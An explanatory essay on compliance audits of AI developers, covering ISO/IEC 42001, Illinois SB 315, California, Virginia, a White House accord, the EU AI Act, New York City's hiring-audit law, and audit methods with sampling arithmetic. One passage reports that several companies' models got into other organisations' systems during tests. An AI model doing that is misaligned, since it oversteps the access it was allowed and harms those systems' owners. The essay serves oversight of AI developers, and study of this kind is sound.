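# Compliance audits of AI developers, and whether they catch harms the rules did not foresee

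## Written standards, conformity and audits

A compliance audit of an AI developer is a systematic, evidence-based check of whether the developer has done what a written standard requires. The standard can be any published text that an auditor can check a developer against, such as a statute, a code of practice, an international standard, or safety rules the company wrote for itself. Banks, airlines and nuclear plants have undergone compliance audits for decades. These audits are newer in AI, where several leading developers now hold certificates from outside auditors and Illinois law requires audits for some companies.

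For example, suppose a developer publishes a safety framework that says "Test every new model for help with biological weapons before release," then releases four models over the next year. An auditor asks for the list of releases and looks for a test record for each, dated before the launch. The company has met the requirement if all four records are there, but not if one is missing or dated after the launch, even if that model turns out to be harmless.

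Conformity means meeting the requirements of a written standard, whatever the results in use. ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI, defines it as "fulfilment of a requirement". (India adopted that standard unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024).) A control is a specific measure meant to reduce a risk, such as a required test or sign-off. In the example, the biological test is the control. According to a note to the ISO definition of "control", controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect, so an auditor can find a control in place even though it has not reduced the risk.

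### Other checks with similar names

People use "audit", "evaluation" and "assessment" loosely, and the differences matter for what a good result means.

An adequacy review examines whether the safeguards are good enough. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, keep it apart from a compliance review, which establishes only whether a company follows its framework. An adequacy reviewer of the invented developer would want to know what score stops a launch, who can overrule the result, and whether one test before release is enough for a model that the company goes on updating afterwards. The compliance auditor needs none of this. (Homewood and colleagues prefer "review" for checks against voluntary texts and keep "audit" for legal duties and more formal work. Both fit the definition of a compliance audit given above.)

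A capability evaluation measures the model itself. Testers might score its answers to questions about laboratory protocols that experts regard as the hard part of making a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of large AI developers, raises the possibility that a test of knowledge about pathogens measures knowledge of general microbiology and is weak evidence of the ability to build a weapon. If the invented developer used a test with this flaw, the compliance auditor would still find four records with the right dates, and the company would pass.

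In a red-team exercise, specialists act as attackers. They try to persuade the model to answer requests it normally refuses, or split a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts, and report which attempts worked. Nobody has to specify in advance what they will find, so red-teaming has some chance of uncovering a problem that no rule mentions.

Certification is a formal statement, usually from an outside body, that a company conforms to a named standard. A company receives it by passing an audit. A certificate might confirm that a developer runs its safety testing the way the standard requires, but a customer could not learn from it how any model scored.

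In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a single audit that both verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to confidential material. Each audit would have an assurance level, meaning how much confidence its conclusions deserve given the access and evidence behind them. They also borrow the accounting term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and what the auditor set out to establish. The classic example in accounting is fraud, which the public assumes a clean audit has ruled out, although the auditor's mandate was narrower.

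Who does the checking also matters. A company carries out a first-party, or internal, audit on itself. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the audit is still internal if the company hires an outside firm to do it on its behalf. A second-party audit is done by someone with their own stake in the result, typically a customer. For example, a hospital group about to buy access to the model might send staff to read the test records. A third-party audit is done by an independent body. Brundage and colleagues argue for third-party audits because companies "checking their own homework" have a poor record in other industries. But auditors can be more or less independent. The company usually picks and pays the auditor, and Homewood and colleagues point out that auditors want to keep large clients.

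### Three kinds of requirement

A rule's design heavily affects what an auditor can observe. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by whether they apply at the planning, acting or output stage of a firm's work. The biological weapons rule could take any of the three forms.

A rule that prescribes an action might read, "Run these 300 questions on every model before release." Coglianese and Lazer call this technology-based regulation. Compliance is easy to audit, because the auditor only has to check whether the question set, the logs and the model version match. But the rule stays fixed once written, and a later model may help an attacker in a way the 300 questions don't cover.

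Written as a required result (performance-based regulation), the rule might read, "No released model may raise a novice's chance of making a dangerous pathogen by more than a stated amount." The company can then choose how to meet the limit, but the auditor needs a way to measure the result before any attack happens. A supervised laboratory trial with harmless organisms could serve as a substitute test, though it would cost money and leave plenty of room for dispute about what it proved.

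Under management-based regulation, a rule requires the company to manage its own risks. It might read: "Identify the severe risks of each model, decide how to test for them, record the findings and correct what fails." The auditor sees a risk register, a test plan, the minutes of the meeting that approved the release and a log of corrections, and can interview the staff who produced them. All of this is evidence about how the company governs itself, using tests and pass marks that it chose.

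Coglianese and Lazer argue that a regulator should require results if it can measure them cheaply, and can prescribe actions if firms resemble one another and their technology is stable. Where neither condition holds, requiring firms to plan for themselves may be the best option left. Their clearest example is meat processing. American inspectors long relied on looking at and smelling carcasses, which does not reveal microbes. Laboratory tests do, but perishable products sometimes have to ship before the results come back, and no two plants work alike. So regulators told each plant to analyse its own hazards, choose the points at which it could control them, set limits and keep records.

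AI fits that description at least as well as meat processing does. Some harms are rare, some appear late, and some are spread across millions of private conversations. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that results are hard to compare between assessors because capability evaluations lack technical standards. Developers build different systems and change them within months, so a prescribed action soon becomes outdated. This is the main reason AI standards mostly tell companies to manage risk and seldom specify actions or results. A standard can also combine these forms. The US Department of Agriculture added limits on *Salmonella* and *E. coli* to its planning rules, and an AI standard could likewise add a few fixed tests to a general duty to manage risk.

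Inspection is difficult when rules let firms write their own plans. When Coglianese and Lazer wrote, the US Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors once a year, and in about half of the visits the product line under inspection was not running, so the inspector read paperwork. Agriculture Department inspectors were in meat plants continuously and could tell whether a plant followed its plan, but they lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was any good. The same gap between compliance and adequacy can arise in audits of AI developers. Inspectors will also struggle to decide whether a procedure is "appropriate" without being arbitrary, but a regulator who replaces the word with a detailed list gives up the flexibility the rule was meant to provide.

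### When the company writes the text

Management rules leave much of the content to the firm, but a company writes the whole of its frontier AI framework. This is a developer's published protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Homewood and colleagues counted twelve companies with such frameworks in May 2025. Two of them, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, had by then committed to outside reviews of whether they followed their frameworks.

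There is a reasonable case for letting developers write the standards they are audited against. A developer knows its models better than any regulator does, people tend to keep rules they consider reasonable, and a published promise at least gives outsiders something definite to check. But a developer that writes its own standard also decides what an auditor will be able to find.

Part of the problem is how commitments are worded. Homewood and colleagues cite a clause in Anthropic's framework saying that the company "may also solicit" outside expert input before its final decisions. No conduct could breach that clause. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, described its own risk thresholds as "speculative". Homewood and colleagues warn that commitments this loose can turn a review into box-ticking. They propose rewriting such clauses so that the company will consult if a stated condition is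 met.

Selective recording of hazards is harder to fix. Coglianese and Lazer observed that a firm gains little by recording a hazard that inspectors would be unlikely to find, especially one that is costly to remedy. Self-management is attractive because firms have inside knowledge, but that knowledge also lets them leave hazards out.

They also showed how enforcement can discourage planning. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that a planning exercise will turn up an improvement worth $1 million to it. The exercise has an expected value of $100,000, and the firm will go ahead if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that the exercise turns up something that benefits only the public, and that the regulator then forces the firm to spend $2 million on it. The expected value falls to minus $100,000, so the firm is better off not planning. The model concerns food and chemical plants,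 but it also applies to any regime that holds AI developers to their frameworks without specifying what the frameworks must cover. Each test a developer promises is another commitment it can fail to meet, which gives it a reason to promise fewer. Concern for reputation counters this incentive, and so would a law that set minimum contents for frameworks.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and who holds it

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two non-governmental bodies, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, so it sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work but does not set a minimum score for models.

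The company first decides which of its activities the system covers. It sets its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, assesses its risks against them, and chooses controls. It must compare these controls with a reference list of 38 in an annex, but it need not use them all and may design others. It records which controls it included or left out, and why, in a document called the statement of applicability. Management then approves the plan and accepts whatever risk remains. The company later conducts internal audits at planned intervals to test the system against the standard and the company's "own requirements". Top management then reviews the system, and the company corrects any problems found.

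None of the 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001 mentions biological weapons. Under the closest one, the company defines and documents how it will verify and validate its systems, and specifies criteria for using those measures. A developer whose risk assessment ranked biological misuse as the top risk would need to show controls for it, but one whose assessment gave a documented reason for treating the risk as negligible might conform without testing for it. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

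The standard includes some provisions for unforeseen harms. Companies must repeat their risk assessments at intervals and when significant changes occur, and the annex lists channels through which staff can raise concerns and outsiders can report adverse impacts. An auditor can check that these channels exist and that someone reads the submissions. But the duty to assess a system's impact on people and societies covers only its intended use and "foreseeable misuse", and the company initially decides what is foreseeable.

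Private certification bodies, not ISO, do the audits and issue the certificates. Accreditation bodies vouch for the certifiers, and a companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers' work. Anda Bologa, writing in 2026 for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as certificate holders.

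Their certificates cover different ranges of systems, so a buyer cannot tell from the words "ISO 42001 certified" alone which of a company's systems an auditor examined. According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page, the company's management system covers its consumer and business products and its models. Anthropic (2025) announced in January 2025 that Schellman Compliance, an accredited certifier, had certified its AI management system. Google's certification covers its cloud platform, Workspace and the Gemini app. One Microsoft certification covers Security Copilot and the models Microsoft offers through Azure AI Foundry, including OpenAI's, and Microsoft (2025) reported another for Microsoft 365 Copilot. IBM's certification covers its Granite family of language models.

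Bologa says the certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately, that nobody can misuse Claude, or that Gemini is free of bias. A company can at least list these known harms in a risk register, where an auditor can look them up. A harm that nobody wrote down is harder to catch. Suppose the invented developer's fourth model, tested for biological weapons on the right date, turns out to keep lonely users in conversation until some of them stop seeing their friends. The framework does not mention this harm, so the auditor had nothing to check, and the developer still passes. The pass might still be indirect evidence about the harm, if companies that keep their test records in order also notice trouble early. It might also have done damage, if customers saw the certificate and stopped asking questions.

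## Laws and agreements that call for audits of AI developers

ISO/IEC 42001 certification is voluntary for AI developers. Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of the largest developers on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. California and Virginia are working out who may act as an AI auditor before deciding which frontier developers need one. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors, but they face no legal penalty if they don't. Under the EU's AI Act, most companies assess themselves. New York City has enforced a law on bias audits of hiring software since 2023, with poor results.

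### Illinois

The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers". A company qualifies if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Both tests are fairly easy to apply, but neither measures danger, so a company that reached the same capabilities with less computing or less revenue would not have to be audited.

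From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, such a company must hire a third party every year to audit its "compliance with the requirements of this Section". This means only Section 10, which covers the company's safety framework and what it discloses about its models. The duties to report critical safety incidents to the state and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor could therefore find a developer compliant even if it had hidden an incident from the state, unless hiding it also violated the framework or made a public statement false. Two law-firm summaries, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) and one by Cooley, describe the audit more broadly than the statute does, as covering compliance with the whole Act.

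Section 10 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including setting the capability thresholds that signal a catastrophic risk (which the Act defines narrowly), securing unreleased model weights, and managing risks from models that only its own staff use. The Act does not set the thresholds or specify which tests to use. The developer must also review the framework every year, publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and send the state regular summaries of its assessments of internal use.

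The auditor works from a statute that lists topics and a company document that supplies the details. If the Illinois law applied to the invented developer, skipping a promised biological weapons test would violate state law as well as the company's own framework. But the developer can change its framework and then has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, and nothing in Section 10 forbids a weaker version. An auditor who finds a launch without a test must therefore first determine which version was in force that day.

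The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the results. These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but the auditor may still want to keep a large client, and the Act does not limit how many years the same auditor may stay. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people who know frontier model safety, but does not need a licence.

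The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" is the name of the rules that the accountants' professional institute issues for auditing financial statements. Those rules offer little help in deciding whether a company tested its model for biological weapons risks as planned, and frontier AI has no settled equivalent. The Act does not define the phrase, and the Illinois General Assembly gave no agency the job of defining it, so two auditors could do very different amounts of work and both claim to have met the standard.

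The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published under the Act. The company may restrict note-taking, ban copies and require the auditor to read everything on its premises. It has reasonable grounds for these limits, since the files may describe how to defeat a model's safeguards. But an auditor who leaves without notes or copies will have trouble defending a disputed finding, and a second auditor could not easily repeat the first one's work.

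The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10, another phrase the Act leaves undefined. The phrase most naturally means that any departures were not material. The report must also describe any material departures and the reasons for them. Suppose the invented developer ran three of its four biological tests before launch and the fourth two days after. Under the statute, one auditor could call that a clerical slip, while another could conclude that the company released a model without knowing whether it was dangerous, which the promise was meant to prevent.

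The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have the power to carry them out. It must explain the auditor's methods and the information behind the opinion. The Act sets no assurance level, so readers need the explanation of methods to tell whether the auditor spent a week on interviews or months examining logs.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer may redact what it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. Officials can ask to see the report, but the developer may redact that copy too. In effect, the developer decides, at least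 at first, which parts of its own audit the state may read. The Act exempts unredacted copies held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain them sometimes.

A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Failing the audit carries no separate penalty, but the attorney general can use the list of deviations to decide what to investigate, and Cooley warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators". The auditor judges whether the developer substantially complied with its framework, but the penalty clause omits the word "substantially", so a developer could in principle pass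 its audit and still owe a penalty for a lapse that the auditor thought minor.

Illinois must list any federal law, regulation or guidance document that has similar aims to its own law and equivalent or stricter rules on incident reporting and third-party audits. A developer may then declare that it will follow the listed federal document instead.

### California and Virginia

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, predates the Illinois law and does not require audits. It took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, much as Illinois will. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose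 the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. New York's RAISE Act is similar and, according to Cooley, does not require independent audits either.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further bills on 9 September 2026, both dealing with the supply of auditors. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes them as a framework for outside audits. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to act on the selection and regulation of "independent verification organizations", bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing the metrics for doing so. The agency must convene working groups on standards and report their findings to the legislature. The legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) mentions no duty on any developer to hire such a body. Early drafts would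 have had private organisations certify models as safe and given certified developers some protection in court.

The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. The public can report misconduct, and auditors who break the rules can lose their registration and be referred to the attorney general. The auditor gives its report to the company it audited.

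The legislature weakened the independence rules before passing the bill. According to the successive digests in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier version barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed it in the 12 months before. The enacted version bars seeking or accepting such a job only "while participating in the audit". It adds a general ban on interests that would reasonably be expected to impair independence, which may cover some of the same cases but is more open to dispute. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the independence and reporting rules, presumably because their profession already has such rules.

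Which audits the register will govern depends on the definition of a covered audit. In an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, the California State Assembly defined it as an audit that a state statute requires an independent third party to perform. If that definition still applies, the register will govern no frontier safety audits until California passes a law requiring them. The register also may not exist in time for Illinois's first audits, which are due in 2028. California's working groups may only just have reported by then.

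Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 directs a legislative commission on technology to study the licensing of independent AI auditors and recommend a bill. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider one in early 2027. The coalition is an advocacy group that favours such audits and advised on the Illinois and California bills, so its forecast may be optimistic.

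### The White House accord

The federal government has so far preferred a promise from AI developers to new regulation. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". Several of the companies had recently disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' systems during tests. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026), compared it to a constitution.

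Each company commits to four layers of checking. First, it monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities, in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and makes sure they do not hack systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" (quoted in WebIndia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026). Finally, an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems they reveal.

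"As intended" means as the company intended, so the auditor has no outside standard to apply. A company could satisfy the third layer with modest controls if it intended nothing more. None of the four commitments requires a company to publish the auditor's report, and a company that ignores the accord risks embarrassment and perhaps White House disapproval. Because the accord is voluntary, it seems unlikely to count as the federal "law, regulation, or guidance document" that could replace the Illinois audit. The signatories did accept that turning the steps into law over time might make sense.

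The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met with the companies. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it now owns. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* give the following deadlines.

| What each company has agreed to do | Due by the end of |
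| --- | --- |
| Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check that the company is keeping to the accord | January 2027 |

Stan points out that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The dates are also in an odd order, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have minimum standards for its controls. An auditor who arrives in December may find little to audit and might help write the standards, in which case the audit firm would later be judging its own work.

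Avani Desai, who heads the assurance firm Schellman, raised that kind of conflict a month before the dates came out. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Desai has an obvious interest, because Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and certified the AI management system of Anthropic, a signatory. The qualifications she wants the industry to adopt are also ones that firms like hers tend to have. Still, the gap is real, since the accord says only "independent", while Illinois at least rules out financial interests and fees that depend on results. Desai also concedes that neither technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, nor assurance professionals,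 who know how to examine controls and evidence, have the background for every part of the job.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act relies on conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows before sale that a product meets the legal requirements. Cooley describes this procedure, the Illinois audit and Vietnam's AI law as part of a wider move towards verifiable compliance. Vietnam's law requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment. The EU procedure is somewhat less rigorous than the comparison suggests, because in most cases nobody from outside takes part.

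The duty applies to "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines mainly by their use. Software that ranks job applicants or scores creditworthiness usually qualifies, whatever model it runs on. The provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the system. For most listed uses, it also registers the system in an EU database. The public can see that the provider made the declaration, but the technical documentation stays with the provider unless an authority asks for it.

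Some systems need assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for this work. A provider of biometric identification software must use one unless it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards, in which case it may choose to do its own assessment. AI inside a product such as a medical device goes through the procedure set by the law for that product, which often includes a notified body.

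Harmonised standards also matter outside biometrics. European standards organisations write them at the European Commission's request, and the Commission then lists them in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a listed standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat its system as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers until someone shows otherwise. In practice, a provider will mostly check itself against the standard rather than the broad wording of the Act, so the people who write the standards may have more say than the legislators over what a provider tests.

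The high-risk rules were to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, largely because the standards were late. Once the rules apply, a provider that breaks them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a large company, that maximum is far higher than the one in Illinois.

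Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate duties under the Act, which do not include a conformity assessment. They can sign a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, to show that they meet the Act. Under the code's safety chapter, providers of the most capable models commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate each model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They may skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and publicly for evaluators and could not appoint any.

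These outside evaluators assess the model, while the Commission's AI Office judges whether the company has kept to the rest of the code. A signatory could therefore satisfy the evaluator provisions without undergoing a third-party compliance audit. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models, with the same ceiling of €15 million or 3% of turnover.

### New York City's Local Law 144

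New York City has the oldest working example of a mandatory AI audit. The city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use software to screen people for jobs or promotions, though the vendor that built the software may commission the audit. They may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and they have posted a summary of the results. They must also tell candidates about the tool in advance.

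The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the highest group's share. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 complies once it posts the figure, although it may still face claims under ordinary discrimination law.

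The calculation leaves out age and disability. A tool that rejected every applicant over 50 could produce perfect ratios for sex and race, and the auditor would still have done everything the law requires. Auditors may also exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids the erratic ratios that small samples give, but the smallest groups can go unexamined.

Few employers posted anything in the law's early months. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched for the disclosures of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its software does. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because an outsider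 who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is violating the law or falls outside it.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, with each day of use counted separately. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department in charge relied mainly on complaints to find violations and had received two in the law's first two years. Three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls about the tools to the city's 311 helpline went to the wrong place. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

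## How an auditor tests a developer against a standard

An auditor decides what a standard requires and what would count as proof, then gives an opinion on whether the company followed it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's frontier AI framework, for example, includes a plan to keep "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". These classifiers are separate AI models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers, and block material that could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. Suppose the invented developer copies this commitment into its own framework and hires an auditor to check it.

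### Scope and period

The auditor and the company first agree on which promises, dates and systems the audit will cover. Dates matter because the auditor has to judge each decision by the version of the framework in force at the time. Five versions of Anthropic's policy took effect between February and July 2026. The 26 May version revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, according to the company's log of updates (Anthropic, 2026).

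The list of systems is harder to get right. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer runs many models at once, including test versions, versions tuned for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. They call it "portfolio blindness" when an auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system and treats it as typical. The invented developer's public chatbot might have the full classifiers while a version for vaccine researchers runs without them. That could be legitimate, since Anthropic's policy allows exemptions from the classifiers for trusted users. But the auditor would need to see the list of exemptions and who approved each one, and an auditor hired to examine only the public chatbot would have no reason to ask. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to widen the scope during the audit.

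### Turning a promise into criteria

An auditor cannot check whether the classifiers are "at least as robust" without knowing which attacks they must resist, how to measure their resistance, and how large a difference could be due to chance.

It is also unclear how far the sentence binds Anthropic. It appears in a column that summarises plans from elsewhere in the policy and, according to a footnote, should not be read as adding separate ones. Another clause commits Anthropic to keep its practices in line with the safeguards described in its latest risk report (published every three to six months), or to track and report noteworthy changes. The auditor has to decide which text governs before testing anything, because a somewhat weaker classifier might be acceptable under this clause, if the company had reported the change, but not under the summary.

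Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to make a framework checkable. The first, which takes the least effort, is to grade each commitment as written, but two reviewers may then interpret the same words differently. The second is to grade the maturity of each of the company's processes on a five-level scale, which they think probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs. The third is to turn each commitment into an objective and list controls that a reviewer can mark "yes" or "no". In their example, the objective is that a model's safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) stays accurate after release. The controls include two named monitors, a quarterly review of threats, and a meeting after each release.

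For the classifier promise, the controls might be:

- The company keeps a working copy of the initial classifiers.
- Before any change goes live, staff run the same set of attacks against the initial classifiers and the new ones.
- The new classifiers let through no more attacks than the initial ones, within a margin set in advance.
- A named manager approves the result before the change.
- Someone outside the classifier team updates the set of attacks every quarter.

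Homewood and colleagues propose that the company, or a firm it hires, write the controls before the review begins. A company that wrote its own framework may therefore also write the test for it. The auditor's main protection is to compare each control with the original promise and object if the control is weaker.

A promise of "adequate mitigations before release" is harder to test, because "adequate" has no baseline. If an internal document defines it as, for example, blocking 99% of a stated set of attacks, the auditor can use that figure. If no such document exists, the auditor can treat the promise as requiring a procedure, in which someone with the authority must decide in writing, before release, that the mitigations are adequate. Anthropic's policy has a procedure of this kind, in which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy,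 make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. An auditor can confirm that they made the decision and when. But this criterion is much weaker, because the company passes whenever its executives call the work adequate.

The auditor can also report that the phrase is untestable. Homewood and colleagues allow for this and suggest requiring reviewers to point out commitments that need a clearer definition. Readers would learn more from such a report than from a pass based on two signatures.

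### Gathering evidence

Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence into structural, procedural, operational and technical tiers. For the classifier promise, the auditor would use structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, to find out who is responsible for the classifiers. Procedural evidence, such as change requests and approval emails, would show whether staff recorded a test for a particular change. The auditor gets operational evidence by interviewing engineers or watching one of them take a change from start to finish. Technical evidence includes system logs, test results and the auditor's own attacks on the classifiers.

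The auditor learns most by comparing sources. Suppose an approval email dates the test of a new classifier to 3 March, but the server log shows the classifier running from 1 March. Staff then released the classifier before they tested it, and an auditor who saw only the email would have passed the release.

The auditor can also repeat the company's tests. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors reproduce a sample of internal evaluations, and compare statistical signatures to confirm that the model under audit is the one customers use. Results can differ by chance when tests are repeated. Suppose the initial classifiers let through 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks, and the new ones let through 26 of another 1,000. Even if the two were equally good, a gap of at least six in either direction would turn up more than a third of the time. Unless the company has set its margin beforehand,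 it can explain away any poor result as noise.

Interviews can reveal habits that nobody wrote down, but staff may fear retaliation or think that speaking up is pointless. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees who expect reviewers to read their messages may move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record. Anonymous reports are a partial remedy. Anthropic promises in its policy to investigate and document staff reports of possible noncompliance, and to update its board on them every quarter, so an auditor could ask for the file. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the company takes anonymous reports through a tool called NAVEX, which its research partners also seem able to use. An empty file could mean either that nothing went wrong or that nobody trusted the channel. AIWI, which campaigns for AI companies to publish their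 whistleblowing policies, wants companies to track how many reports they receive and how many are anonymous. Those counts would help an auditor judge which explanation is right.

Outsiders can check whether a developer has published the documents it promised, but they need inside access to discover that it skipped a classifier test. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for the danger of losing control of a model.

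### Design and operation

An auditor tests each control in two ways. In the first, a test of design, the auditor checks whether following the control would be enough to keep the developer's promise. Suppose the developer compares new classifiers with old ones on 1,000 English attack prompts, all written in the year the initial classifiers came out. The new classifiers could match the old ones on all 1,000 and still be weaker against attacks in Hindi, so the control is badly designed even if staff run it perfectly.

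In a test of operation, the auditor checks whether staff carried out the control throughout the period. The auditor should start from the log of changes to the live system and look for a matching test for each change. An auditor who started from the team's file of tests would confirm that those tests took place but miss any change that nobody had tested.

A compliance auditor who tests a control's design comes close to reviewing whether the control is adequate, but still measures it against what the developer promised. If the developer promised that new classifiers would be "at least as robust" as the initial ones, it conforms even if both miss the same whole class of attack.

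### What a sample can show

Auditors rarely have time to check everything, so Homewood and colleagues propose that the reviewer test a random set of controls for each objective. A reviewer who picked three of the five classifier controls above at random would have a 40% chance of missing any particular one.

Auditors also check a sample of the occasions when staff should have carried out a control. If the developer changed its classifiers 40 times in a year and skipped the required test twice, an auditor who checked 20 changes at random would miss both lapses about 24% of the time. With so few changes, it makes sense to check all 40.

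Some lists are too long to check in full, so the auditor checks a random sample. Suppose the framework also requires staff to review, within a day, every conversation flagged as dangerous, and they miss the deadline in 5% of cases. If the sample is small compared with the full list, the chance that staff met the deadline in all *n* sampled cases is about 0.95ⁿ. An auditor who checks 20 cases therefore has about a 36% chance of finding no missed deadlines, and one who checks 59 still has about a 4.8% chance. If staff missed the deadline in only 1% of cases, the auditor would have to check 299 to bring the chance of finding none down to about 5%.

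The same arithmetic gives a limit on the failure rate when an auditor finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean results is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no failures in 59 trials, the bound is about 5%, and with one failure it is about 8%.

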